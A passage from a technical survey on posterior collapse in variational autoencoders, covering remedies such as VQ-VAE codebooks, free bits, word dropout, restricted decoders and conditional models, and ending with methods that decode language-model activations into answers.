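One can also make the rate constant. The vector-quantized VAE (VQ-VAE), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in 2017, has a codebook of $K$ learned vectors. The encoder outputs a vector, and the model replaces it with the nearest codebook entry before passing it to the decoder. The encoder's distribution therefore puts probability 1 on a single entry. If the prior gives every entry probability $1/K$, the KL term is

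$$1\cdot\log\frac{1}{1/K} = \log K$$

for every input, as Razavi and colleagues point out. With 512 entries, that is 6.2 nats for each code the encoder sends. A constant has no gradient, so training can't improve the objective by emptying the code, and any use the decoder makes of it is free. The drawback is that a simple input gets the same rate as a complicated one.

The constant is also only an upper limit on the information. If the encoder chose the same entry for every input, the KL term would still be $\log K$, but the code would carry no information. More often, the encoder uses only some of the entries. Training moves an entry only when the encoder selects it, so an entry that starts far from all the encoder outputs may stay there unused. If a model with 512 entries uses just 64 of them, each code carries at most $\log 64$, or 4.2 nats. The KL term is the same however many entries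 are used, so detecting this problem requires counting how often the encoder picks each one. A common fix is to move unused entries onto current encoder outputs.

### Starting from a trained encoder

Free bits removes the penalty on a small amount of information, but the encoder still has to learn to encode something useful. Li, He and colleagues start with an encoder that already does this, taken from a plain autoencoder, and pair it with an untrained decoder, as in their annealing experiment. They train both with a minimum amount of information for each dimension, raising the weight on the KL term from 0 to 1 over ten epochs. In their preliminary tests, keeping the autoencoder's trained decoder as well gave worse perplexity.

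Without the minimum, pretraining had left the code empty or nearly so. Adding it changed the outcome:

| Dataset and model | Perplexity | Reconstruction loss | KL term | Negative ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, language model | 100.5 | – | – | – |
| Penn Treebank, aggressive encoder training | 99.8 | 100.3 | 0.9 | 101.2 |
| Penn Treebank, pretraining and minimum 4 | 96.2 | 96.9 | 5.0 | 101.9 |
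| Penn Treebank, pretraining and minimum 8 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 11.0 | 103.6 |
| Yahoo, language model | 60.8 | – | – | – |
| Yahoo, aggressive encoder training | 59.8 | 322.7 | 5.7 | 328.4 |
| Yahoo, pretraining and minimum 6 | 59.2 | 317.4 | 12.1 | 329.5 |

Pretraining made each nat in the code more useful. On the Penn Treebank, with a split minimum of 7 and no pretraining, the code improved reconstruction by 2.3 nats with a KL term of 6.7. With pretraining and a minimum of 8, it improved reconstruction by 8.7 nats with a KL term of 11.0. Zhu and colleagues also found a benefit on Yahoo, where free bits with a pretrained encoder had a mutual information of 6.8 and a likelihood almost five nats better than free bits without one. Training took about twice as long as for a plain VAE.

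Choosing a model by its ELBO, which includes the encoder's error, would have been a mistake here. In the Penn Treebank comparison, the model with a minimum of 8 has the worst ELBO. But when Li, He and colleagues estimate perplexity with 1,000 samples per sentence, its perplexity is lower than that of the language model and every method without pretraining.

The VAE's code was also more robust to changes in word order than a plain autoencoder's. Li, He and colleagues swapped pairs of words in short sentences from SNLI and measured how well the decoder recovered the original. After one swap, the autoencoder had the lower loss, 26.1 against 27.9, but after four its loss was 63.1 and the VAE's was only 30.9. The VAE was still poor at exact reconstruction. It scored 8.6 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the original, while the autoencoder scored 60.8.

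### Minimums in recent language models

Free bits is still in use. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compresses every four tokens into one vector and trains a language model to predict the next vector instead of the next token. The vectors come from a VAE with 128 dimensions and a KL weight of only 0.001. Its decoder sees no earlier tokens, so it depends on the code, but 71 of the 128 dimensions collapsed anyway. A plain autoencoder had recovered over 99.9% of tokens with just ten dimensions, so most of the 128 were unnecessary.

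Spare dimensions hurt the language model's performance here, though they are often harmless. A collapsed dimension is pure noise, and the model had to predict vectors that were more than half noise. Shao and colleagues score the language model on samples of its output (higher is better). It scored 3.99 with vectors from a plain autoencoder, 3.48 with the partly collapsed VAE, and 4.13 once they set a minimum of 0.5 nats per dimension.

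Their minimums add up to 64 nats, but four tokens hold at most about 50, even with a large vocabulary. The rest must be mismatch with the prior, which includes storing the same information in several dimensions. Shao and colleagues want this repetition because it lets the decoder recover the tokens when the predicted vector is slightly off. They encourage more of it by randomly dropping parts of the vector during training. The same setting would be wasteful for someone who wanted a compact description of the text.

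François Fleuret's *The Free Transformer* (2025) gives an ordinary autoregressive language model a random code at each token, with an allowance of information that the code can carry without penalty. In a small synthetic test, each sequence contained a block of one repeated letter at a random position, with a few noise characters scattered over the sequence. With a tiny allowance, the model behaved like one without a code. As Fleuret raised the allowance, the code held the position of the block, and then the noise as well. At the largest setting, the code held the whole sequence, and the decoder learned to copy from it. Copying works only when an encoder has seen the sequence, so the model generated incorrect sequences when it drew a random code. Too large an allowance therefore ruins generation, even though the reconstruction loss is excellent.

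### What a minimum leaves open

Once the rate is fixed or free, using the code adds no further penalty, but the decoder may still ignore it. The KL term can meet its minimum through mismatch with the prior, as it did in the collapsed δ-VAE, and raising the minimum can make this worse. In the figures that Zhu and colleagues collected for free bits on Yelp, raising the minimum from 4 to 5 increased the KL term from 4.0 to 4.9 but lowered the mutual information from 1.9 to 1.3. The code may also carry information about the input that the decoder doesn't use. With batch normalization, for example, the encoder's means must vary between inputs, but they could vary with some feature that doesn't help the decoder.

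A nat about a review's first word also counts as much towards the minimum as a nat about the review's topic. Text VAEs with a minimum of 8 nats used much of it to encode first words. Raising the minimum adds more of whatever information is easiest for the encoder to send.

Razavi and colleagues tried to influence what each code describes by computing it only from the current and later parts of the input, leaving out the earlier parts that the decoder already sees. They wanted codes to describe later elements because such a code can improve many predictions while adding to the KL term only once. A code that describes only the current element can't lower the total loss, because the KL term rises by at least as much as the reconstruction improves. On CIFAR-10, the restricted encoder made a small decoder slightly worse, at 3.07 bits per dimension instead of 3.04. It improved a medium-sized decoder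 with a high committed rate from 3.32 to 3.22 and made almost no difference to the largest decoder. Without a committed rate, the restricted encoder collapsed within a few thousand steps.

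## Weakening the decoder or hiding its inputs

Annealing and free bits change the penalty on the information in the code. Another group of remedies instead limits what the decoder can use besides the code. The code must then supply whatever the decoder can't work out from its remaining inputs, or the reconstruction gets worse.

Suppose the decoder predicts each element $x_i$ from the code and a context $c_i$, which contains only some of the earlier elements. With an empty code, its average loss is at least the sum of the entropies $H(x_i|c_i)$. With a good code, the total of distortion and rate can fall as low as $H$, the entropy of the data. The most that a code can improve the ELBO is therefore

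$$G = \sum_i H(x_i|c_i) - H.$$

If the context is the whole history, $G$ is zero by the chain rule. Even a small encoder error then makes an empty code better, as in the bits-back argument. Hiding part of the history can make $G$ positive.

Suppose each sequence is ten coin flips, either all heads or all tails with equal probability, so $H$ is 0.69 nats. A decoder that sees all earlier flips can predict every flip except the first, so it needs no code. A decoder with no history and no code loses 0.69 nats on every flip, or 6.93 in total, and a code could save 6.24. If training hides each earlier flip with probability one half, the loss without a code averages 1.39 nats, and a code could save 0.69. But if the decoder sees only the previous flip, $G$ is zero again because that flip determines the next, so limiting the decoder to recent elements doesn't help when each element is enough to predict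 the next.

### Word dropout

Bowman and colleagues hid a random share of the previous words during training by replacing each with an unknown-word token. The architecture stays the same, and the finished model can use every previous word when it generates text.

Bowman and colleagues compared several word dropout rates on a corpus of about 80 million sentences, mostly from novels. As they hid more words, the KL term rose and the overall likelihood got somewhat worse. They also drew codes from the prior and let the decoder pick the most probable word at each step. Without dropout, this gave short lines of dialogue that ended in "he said". With a quarter of the words hidden in training, it gave a full sentence about a woman who follows a man to the door. With half hidden, one sample repeated "once again", and with all of them hidden, the output was no longer grammatical English. They didn't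 retune the other settings for each rate, which may exaggerate the differences.

When the decoder sees no previous words, a code may offset only a small part of the resulting increase in loss. On the Penn Treebank, hiding those words raised the loss by 35 nats, and adding the code lowered it by only about ten nats. Even then, the KL term was far smaller than the reconstruction loss.

Ordinary dropout, which sets random parts of each word's vector to zero, did not get the decoder to use the code, probably because the remaining parts still identify the word.

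### Learning which words to hide

Miladinović and colleagues derive what word dropout does to the objective. If training hides the previous word $x_{i-1}$ with probability $d_i$, the expected objective becomes

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) - \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\sum_i d_i \log\frac{p(x_i|x_{<i},z)}{p(x_i|x_{<i-1},z)}.$$

The logarithm measures how much the previous word helps predict the next one, beyond what the earlier words and the code provide. Suppose the decoder gives "of" a probability of 0.9 after "in front", but only 0.05 if "front" is hidden. The logarithm is then 2.9 nats, and at a dropout rate of 40% the average penalty is 1.2 nats. The model can reduce this penalty by making better use of the earlier words or by putting more information into the code. The formula accounts for only one hidden word at a time, while real dropout often hides several, so the formula probably understates the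 penalty.

The example also shows a weakness of uniform dropout, because hiding words at random makes set phrases, as well as topics, useful to store in the code. Miladinović and colleagues therefore train a second network, the adversary, to choose which words to hide. It reads the whole sentence and gives each word a random score, and training hides the lowest-scoring words, up to a fixed share of the sentence. The VAE learns to raise the ELBO while the adversary learns to lower it. An extra penalty keeps the scores close to pure noise, and when the penalty is set high, the method becomes uniform dropout again.

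| Training | Yahoo perplexity | Yahoo negative ELBO | Yahoo KL term | Yelp perplexity | Yelp negative ELBO | Yelp KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word dropout | 60.3 | 328.8 | 4.2 | 40.1 | 356.4 | 2.3 |
| Uniform, 40% hidden | 59.6 | 329.5 | 14.4 | 38.5 | 354.2 | 5.9 |
| Adversarial, 30% hidden | 59.1 | 328.4 | 14.4 | 38.2 | 354.2 | 6.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from word dropout, and the adversary adds little. On Yahoo, the adversary reached the same KL term while hiding fewer words. It tended to hide verbs in image captions and words such as "what" and "how" in questions, and usually left punctuation and articles visible. All three models also used KL annealing and gave the decoder extra connections to the code, which may be why the code stayed in use even without dropout. The mutual information estimate for both dropout models on Yahoo is 13.6 nats, above the limit of 11.5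 for a dataset of 100,000 texts, so the KL term is more reliable here.

### Shortening the decoder's reach

A recurrent decoder has no fixed limit on how far back it can look. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Variational Autoencoders for Text Modeling using Dilated Convolutions*, replaced it with a convolutional network, whose reach the designer can set exactly. Each layer combines three positions, and a dilation of $d$ places them $d$ steps apart. With filters of width $k$, the reach is

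$$(k-1)\sum_l d_l + 1,$$

where $d_l$ is the dilation of layer $l$. Three layers with dilations 1, 2 and 4 give a reach of 15 words. Adding dilations of 8 and 16 gives 63, and repeating that stack of five layers two or three times gives 125 or 187.

They trained each size both with and without a code. The VAEs in the table start from an encoder pretrained as a language model, and their losses are negative ELBOs.

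| Reach in words | Yahoo, no code | Yahoo, VAE | KL term | Yelp, no code | Yelp, VAE | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 345.3 | 335.9 | 13.9 | 371.2 | 363.7 | 10.3 |
| 63 | 338.3 | 334.6 | 12.6 | 366.5 | 360.7 | 9.1 |
| 125 | 335.4 | 332.1 | 10.0 | 363.5 | 359.1 | 7.6 |
| 187 | 336.5 | 335.8 | 3.8 | 364.8 | 364.7 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited (LSTM) | 334.9 | 339.2 | 0.0 | 362.7 | 368.9 | 4.7 |

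On Yahoo, the code improves the decoder with the shortest reach by 9.4 nats and the one with the longest reach by only 0.7. A reach of 125 words gives the best likelihood on both datasets. With a reach of 15 words, the code holds the most information, but not enough to make up for the context the decoder loses.

Reach can't be the whole explanation, though. The texts in both datasets average fewer than 100 words, so a reach of 125 already covers most of them. Increasing it to 187 adds five layers but little context, yet the KL term on Yahoo falls from 10.0 to 3.8. The size of the network, or the difficulty of training it, probably matters too.

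The 125-word VAE beat the LSTM language model by 2.8 nats on Yahoo and 3.6 on Yelp. Yang and colleagues present this as the first positive language-modelling result for a VAE, but the advantage depended on a weak baseline. In Long and colleagues' comparison, an LSTM language model scores 328.0 on Yahoo and 358.1 on Yelp, better than any of these VAEs.

### Choosing what the code carries

Chen and colleagues control what the code contains by limiting the decoder. The designer lets the decoder see the information that the code should leave out, so that only the rest has to come through the code. To get a code that describes shapes but not textures, they let the decoder see only a small window of pixels next to the one it is predicting.

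Suppose a decoder draws a symmetrical vase row by row. In each of 20 rows, the left edge moves one pixel left, one pixel right or not at all, with equal probability, and the right edge mirrors it. The decoder sees only a window 5 pixels wide, and the vase is at least 15 pixels wide, so it can't see the left edge when it reaches the right one. Without a code, its loss is $\log 3$, or 1.1 nats, for each edge in each row, which adds up to 44 nats. A code that describes the outline adds 22 nats to the KL term but makes both edges predictable, so the total loss falls to 22 nats. If the decoder could see the full history, it could work out the right edge from the left, and the code wouldn't reduce the total loss.

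The exact positions of the speckles stay out of the code. The window shows how dense and how large the speckles are, but their positions are random, so storing a position would add as much to the KL term as it would remove from the reconstruction term. Colour also stays out, because the decoder can predict the colour of each glaze pixel from its neighbours. If the code needs to include colour, for example for recognising objects, the window can be limited to a greyscale version of the neighbouring pixels.

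Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. The code kept fairly detailed shapes when the window was small, but only rough outlines when it was larger. Codes often lost part of the colour until they made the window greyscale, and the reconstructed objects were then easier to recognise. They also suggest the reverse design, giving the decoder a coarse, shrunken version of the earlier pixels so that the code has to hold the fine detail.

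On MNIST, the code held 19.2 bits per image, compared with 37.3 for the same VAE with a decoder that saw no other pixels. Reconstructions kept the overall structure of the digit, but details such as stroke width sometimes changed. The code also made up for a good deal of what the window hid:

| Dataset | Windowed decoder, no code | Windowed decoder with code |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (randomly binarized) | 87.55 | 78.53 |
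| Omniglot | 95.02 | 90.98 |
| Caltech-101 silhouettes | 89.26 | 77.36 |

The figures are negative log-likelihoods in nats. All three models with a code matched or beat the best earlier results, so a model with a restricted decoder can still perform well.

The method depends on knowing the scale of the important information. In Omniglot, small strokes distinguish one character from another, and a decoder whose window covers those strokes can generate them without relying on the code. Some reconstructions were therefore different characters from the originals.

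### The case for a strong decoder

Long and colleagues object that a weaker decoder avoids collapse by giving up some of the model's expressive power. In their experiments on Yahoo, word dropout raised the KL term from 0.0 to 5.4, but it also raised the negative log-likelihood from 328.6 to 330.7. On Yelp, the negative log-likelihood rose from 358.1 to 362.2, and the KL term reached only 1.0.

These results conflict with those of Miladinović and colleagues, who found that word dropout improved perplexity. Their decoder had twice as many hidden units, and they tuned the dropout and learning rates. A larger network is more likely to overfit 100,000 texts, so dropout may have helped partly by preventing that. Training the same decoder with word dropout but no code would show how much of the improvement comes from the code.

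Long and colleagues leave the decoder unchanged and modify the encoder, taking the maximum of each hidden unit over all positions. A recurrent encoder usually passes on only its last hidden state, which mostly reflects the last words of the text, so different texts get similar codes. Their change gave a KL term of 3.7 and a negative log-likelihood of 327.2 on Yahoo, and 3.1 and 356.0 on Yelp. Both likelihoods are better than the plain language model's. Demisse also leaves the decoder unchanged, but reduces the noise in the code.

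*MacTok* (2026) compresses images into codes for an image generator. It hides part of each image from the encoder but still trains the decoder to rebuild the whole image, and argues that this forces the code to be informative. But masking the encoder's input can't give the encoder more information about the image, and it removes nothing from the decoder's input. Masking may change which features the code captures, but the principle behind word dropout doesn't explain why it would prevent collapse.

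### Skip connections from the code

In a deep decoder, the code often enters only at the first layer, and each later layer can lose some of it. Dieng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding Latent Variable Collapse with Generative Skip Models*, feed the code into every layer:

$$h^{(l+1)} = s\big(W_l^{(h)} f_l(h^{(l)}) + W_l^{(z)} z\big)$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$, $f_l$ is the layer's usual computation, the $W$ matrices are learned weights and $s$ is a nonlinear function. The added connections make the code easier to use without hiding any of the decoder's other inputs. They prove that the mutual information between data and code is at least as high with these connections as it is in the same decoder without them. The theorem doesn't cover two networks trained separately, so the experiments are better evidence.

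With a one-layer PixelCNN on MNIST, the connections made almost no difference. With nine layers, they raised the KL term from 7.1 to 9.3, increased the number of active units from 8 to 13 out of 20, and improved the ELBO by 0.5 nats. On Omniglot, they raised the nine-layer model's KL term from 4.4 to 6.1 and again slightly improved the ELBO.

The benefit was much smaller for text. On Yahoo, skip connections only raised the KL term of a one-layer LSTM decoder from 0.005 to 0.34. That decoder already received the code at every word and had no deeper layers where the code could be lost. Long and colleagues report a KL term of 4.5 for a skip model on the same data, so the result seems to depend on the training setup. When Dieng and colleagues combined skip connections with semi-amortized training, the KL term rose from 5.5 to 15.1, but perplexity worsened from 59.9 to 60.9.

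A decoder can ignore its code even when it has both skip connections and a limited context. *Scalable Language Models with Posterior Inference of Latent Thought Vectors* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Transformer decoder that sees only the previous 256 tokens and receives separate code vectors at every layer. With an ordinary encoder, it still collapsed despite careful annealing, and its samples were highly repetitive. The same decoder used its code when Kong and colleagues removed the encoder and fitted the distribution over codes to each text by gradient descent. The encoder's inaccuracy was probably the main obstacle, although 256 tokens is also enough context to predict most words well.

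### Which restriction to use

If the decoder is deep, skip connections are worth trying first because they neither weaken it nor hide its inputs. If the code still carries no information, the choice of method depends on what the code should contain and whether the finished model has to generate fluent output.

Hiding inputs is the better choice if the decoder is recurrent, or if it needs its full history after training. A reasonable starting range is 20 to 40% of the words, and repetitive samples are a sign that the rate is too high. If the content of the code matters more than training time, an alternative is Bosc and Vincent's two-stage training, which hides the previous words only while the encoder learns.

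Shortening the decoder's context window makes sense if the code should hold structure above a known scale, such as the shape of an object. The window should be large enough to cover the details the code can leave out, but too small to cover the structure the code should keep. Training the same decoder without a code is also useful, because the difference in loss shows how much the code recovers. Comparing with a strong decoder that sees its full history shows how much the restriction still raises the loss.

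Shrinking the decoder is worth doing only if it is larger than the data can support. In Dieng and colleagues' PixelCNN experiments on MNIST, going from nine layers to one raised the KL term from 7.1 to 13.3 but worsened the ELBO by 6.6 nats. The exception was a plain decoder with no access to other pixels, where going from four layers to two raised the KL term from 21.0 to 24.2 and improved the ELBO by 2.2 nats. Shrinking also gives the designer little control over what moves into the code, because a smaller network gets worse at textures and grammar as well as at global structure.

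## Conditional generators, whose other inputs can replace the code

A conditional generator's output has to match an input called the condition, such as the source sentence in translation or the drawing in a model that turns drawings into photographs. The condition can make the code redundant, just as previous words can. Training can hide previous words from the decoder, but it can't hide the condition, because the decoder needs it to produce a matching output.

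A conditional VAE adds the condition $c$ to every part of the ELBO:

$$\log p(x|c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,c)}\big[\log p(x|z,c)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,c)\,\|\,p(z|c)\big)$$

During training, the encoder receives both the condition and the real output. During generation, there is no real output to encode, so the model draws the code from the prior.

### What the code adds to the condition

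Without a code, a perfect decoder has an average loss of $H(x|c)$, the uncertainty about the output that remains once the condition is known. With a code, the loss is $H(x|z,c)$. The code therefore improves the reconstruction by

$$I(x;z|c) = H(x|c) - H(x|z,c),$$

and anything in the code that the condition already contains is worth nothing.

Suppose shoes come in eight equally likely colours and a model has to turn an outline into a photograph. A code that specifies the colour improves the reconstruction by $\log 8$, or 2.08 nats. If the model is also given the material, and each material comes in only two colours, the same code improves it by 0.69 nats. If the model is given the colour, the code is useless, although it still has 2.08 nats of mutual information with the photograph.

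A rich condition makes collapse more likely because it reduces how much the code can help the decoder without reducing the encoder's error. The condition is also informative from the first training step, when the code is still mostly noise, so the decoder learns to rely on the condition first. For an autoregressive decoder with a full history, a code adds nothing in the ideal case, even without a condition. In practice a code can still make up for the decoder's weaknesses, but a good condition makes up for some of the same ones.

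### A prior that depends on the condition

A conditional VAE can keep the fixed prior $p(z)$ or learn a prior $p(z|c)$ from the condition. The choice determines what the KL term penalizes. With a fixed prior, its average is

$$I(x;z|c) + I(c;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

so the model also pays for every nat that repeats the condition. With a learned prior, the average is

$$I(x;z|c) + \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|c)\,\|\,p(z|c)\big)\big],$$

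and repetition costs nothing once the prior has learned to predict it. For example, suppose that for some condition the encoder gives every output a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The KL term is 1.44 nats against the standard Gaussian prior, but zero against a learned prior with the same mean and standard deviation.

A learned prior therefore makes the KL term a better measure of what the code adds, but it undermines two other checks. The encoder's means can vary between inputs just because the condition does, so every dimension can count as active while the KL term is zero. Measuring variation in the difference between the encoder's mean and the prior's mean avoids this. Swapping codes between unrelated inputs can also mislead, because the wrong code may repeat the wrong condition and raise the loss even if the code added nothing to the condition. A fairer test swaps codes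 between two outputs with the same condition, or replaces the encoder's code with one drawn from $p(z|c)$.

Calixto, Rios and Aziz (2018), in *Latent Variable Model for Multi-modal Translation*, compared a fixed and a learned prior in a model that translates English image captions into German. The model also learns to predict image features from the code, but it needs no image once trained. With 29,000 training captions, the fixed prior gave a BLEU score of 37.6 and the learned prior 37.4, compared with 35.0 for a translation model without a code. When they added 145,000 German captions with machine-translated English sources, the learned prior did considerably better on validation data. They suggest this is because a learned prior can adapt to whether the English is original or machine-translated, which a fixed prior can't.

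In the fixed-prior version, the encoder reads only the English sentence, so the code is a noisy function of the condition and adds no information to it ($I(x;z|c)$ is zero). The improvement over the model without a code probably comes from the extra training signal that the images provide, or from the noise acting as regularization.

A code can add information when the condition leaves several outputs possible. In *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) predict a network's representation of the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. A parked car in a street scene might hide a fire hydrant or a pedestrian, and a predictor without a random code can give only one answer. Their encoder receives the representations of both the visible and the hidden parts, while a learned prior receives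 only the visible ones. The KL term limits how much information about the hidden parts the encoder can put in the code. Without that limit, the predictor would rely on information that is missing when the code comes from the prior. Giakoumoglou and colleagues report that different codes produce completions with different meanings for the same visible image, so the predictor uses its code.

### Images: a generator that ignored its noise

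A generator can ignore its code even when no KL term penalizes it. Isola, Zhu and colleagues found this with pix2pix (2017), which turns one kind of image into another, such as an outline into a photograph. It is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator $G$ learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator $D$, can't tell from real ones. The training problem is

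$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(c,x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(c,G(c,z))\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-G(c,z)\|_1,$$

where $z$ is random noise and the last term is the absolute difference between the generated and the real image.

The last term discourages use of the noise. Since $z$ is independent of the real image, it can't help the generator match that image, and the best output for a given outline is the same for every $z$. Suppose handbags with a certain outline are black (pixel value 0) 60% of the time and white (pixel value 1) 40% of the time. A generator that always makes them black has an average error of 0.40 per pixel, while one that uses the noise to reproduce the real proportions has an error of 0.48. The discriminator could in principle detect the missing white bags, but it scores one image at a time, and each black bag looks realistic.

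In early experiments the generator learned to ignore the noise, so Isola and colleagues removed that input. They used dropout inside the generator as the only source of randomness, but the outputs still varied only slightly.

BicycleGAN, from Jun-Yan Zhu, Richard Zhang and colleagues (2017), makes the code useful by training in two directions. In one, an encoder $E$ computes a code from the real photograph, and the generator has to rebuild the photograph from the outline and that code. The code now says something about the target, so the absolute-error term rewards using it. A KL term keeps the codes close to the prior. In the other direction, the model draws a random code, generates an image, and has to recover the code from that image:

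$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|z - E(G(c,z))\|_1$$

If the generator ignores $z$, the image contains no information about it, and the encoder's best guess is zero. For a standard Gaussian, that gives an average absolute error of about 0.8 per dimension. The generator can reduce this error only by making its output depend on $z$.

However, this loss doesn't require the dependence to be meaningful. When the BicycleGAN team trained both the generator and the encoder on it, the networks tended to hide the code in the image without producing distinct kinds of output. The team therefore updated only the generator on this loss, so that the generator had to vary features that the encoder had learned to read from real photographs.

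The team measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between outputs for the same input, using a learned measure of how different two images look. They also asked people to tell generated images from real ones. These are the approximate results:

| Model | Diversity | Images that people took for real |
|---|---|---|
| pix2pix with noise | 0.01 | 28% |
| Encoding real images, no KL term | 0.20 | 14% |
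| Encoding real images, with KL term | 0.10 | 25% |
| Recovering random codes only | 0.09 | 29% |
| BicycleGAN (both directions) | 0.11 | 34% |
| Random pairs of real images | 0.26 | – |

Diversity alone is a poor target. The model without a KL term has the most varied outputs but the least realistic ones, because codes drawn from the prior are unlike those its generator trained on. The diversity score for the model that recovers random codes is too high, because the team left out of the average the roughly 15% of inputs for which it gave identical outputs. Pairs of real images set an upper limit that no good model should reach, because they differ in outline as well as in everything else.

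The basic control is to hold the outline fixed and compare outputs for different codes with outputs for a single constant code. Applying one image's code to other outlines shows whether the code controls anything recognisable. For example, if the code of a red shoe makes other outlines red too, it carries colour. A code that changes only the texture of a few pixels may raise the diversity score without being of much use.

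### Dialogue: predicting the reply's words from the code

In dialogue, the condition is the conversation so far and the output is the next reply. A decoder that sees the conversation and its own previous words can do well by producing safe, general replies. For instance, the model that Fu and colleagues trained with a single rise in the KL weight often answered "i'm not sure".

Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi added another prediction task to a conditional VAE for dialogue in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models* (2017). A small network reads the code and the conversation and predicts which words the reply contains, regardless of order. It gives every vocabulary word $w$ a score $f_w(z,c)$, and the same distribution applies at every position:

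$$\log p(x_{\text{bow}}|z,c) = \sum_i \log \frac{\exp f_{x_i}(z,c)}{\sum_w \exp f_w(z,c)}$$

The model maximises the ELBO plus the average of this term, the bag-of-words loss. The additional network never sees the reply's previous words, so if the reply is about a college in Ohio and the conversation hasn't mentioned Ohio, only the code can make "ohio" likely. Like the decoder Bosc and Vincent used to train their encoder, this loss favours words that indicate the topic over information about the opening.

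Zhao and colleagues tested the loss without a conditioning input by training a text VAE on the Penn Treebank, with and without KL annealing. Their perplexity figures cover only reconstruction, not the KL term.

| Training | Reconstruction perplexity | KL term |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 122.0 | 0.05 |
| KL annealing | 111.5 | 2.0 |
| Bag-of-words loss | 97.7 | 7.4 |
| Both | 73.0 | 15.9 |

The code clearly helps the main decoder, whose perplexity falls as the KL term rises. But at roughly 22 words per sentence, the drop in perplexity from 122.0 to 73.0 improves the reconstruction by about 11 nats, while the KL term rises by 16, so the ELBO gets worse. With annealing alone, the two changes roughly cancel. The bag-of-words loss rewards information about the words a second time, so the encoder includes it even when doing so lowers the ELBO.

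On telephone conversations, a model without a code had a perplexity of 35.4, while the conditional VAE with the bag-of-words loss had a perplexity of 20.2 and a KL term of 11.4. The two perplexities aren't directly comparable, because the VAE's encoder took the reply being predicted as input.

A high KL term is also weaker evidence that the decoder uses the code here than in an ordinary VAE, because the small network's loss rewards an informative code even if the main decoder ignores it. The control is to replace the encoder's code with one drawn from $p(z|c)$ and run the main decoder on the same conversation and reply. If the reply's loss doesn't rise, the decoder isn't using what the encoder adds. Comparing replies generated with codes from the prior to replies from the model without a code then shows whether the extra information makes the replies more varied.

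### Questions about an activation

A language model can also decode another model's activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about a target model's activations. They put an instruction, such as a persona to adopt, before an ordinary prompt and recorded the target model's activations on the prompt. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned the decoder, a copy of the target model, to answer those questions given the recorded activations.

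In this setting the activation is the code, the answer is the output, and the question is part of the condition. The decoder's own knowledge is a further rival input. There is no encoder to train and no KL term, so the code can't become empty. The decoder can still ignore it, because training only lowers

$$-\log p(\text{answer}\,|\,\text{activation}, \text{question}).$$

The decoder can do well without using the activation if a question's wording usually reveals its answer. If the activation mainly helps the decoder reconstruct the target's prompt, its answers may contain no information about the target beyond what a reader could infer from that prompt.

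Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the method with more varied training data. Their oracle's prompt has a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the vector $h$ at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The training data include questions about instructions, yes-or-no classification, and a task in which the oracle predicts 1 to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The request in that last task is nearly the same every time, so the oracle has to get the answer from the activations. This is much like hiding the previous words from a text decoder. With the total fixed at 400,000 training examples, giving 60% of them to this task improved most of the test scores.

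The most convincing results come from tests where the secret appears in neither the question nor the prompt. Some target models had learned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the target's internals. The oracle had trained only on the original model's activations, so it couldn't have learned the secrets during training.

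### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether answers like these depend on the target model at all. The paper calls information privileged if it is available in the model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. The tests cover the trained LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into an untrained model.

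They began with a benchmark from earlier work, which asks for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, they gave the same language model the original text and the question but no activation. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

| Model | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Text and question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
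| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The activation gave no overall advantage over the text. The decoder could have been recovering the text from the activation, but this result doesn't prove it, so Li and colleagues tested whether the text could be recovered. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from all of its activations at layer 15, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. Average accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the LatentQA decoder reading the same layer. A good score on the benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a decoder has read the model's knowledge or only its input.

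Li and colleagues next tested the decoder on facts that only the target had been trained on. They invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on biographies of them. When the attributes matched what a reader might guess from the names, the LatentQA decoder got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, it got the country right 3% of the time. With wholly invented attributes, it scored zero on all six. The 72% evidently came from guessing the country from the name.

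They also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the decoder but not to the target. The decoder then answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, although the target's activations couldn't contain the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were lucky guesses. Even so, the decoder must have taken the invented values from its own memory.

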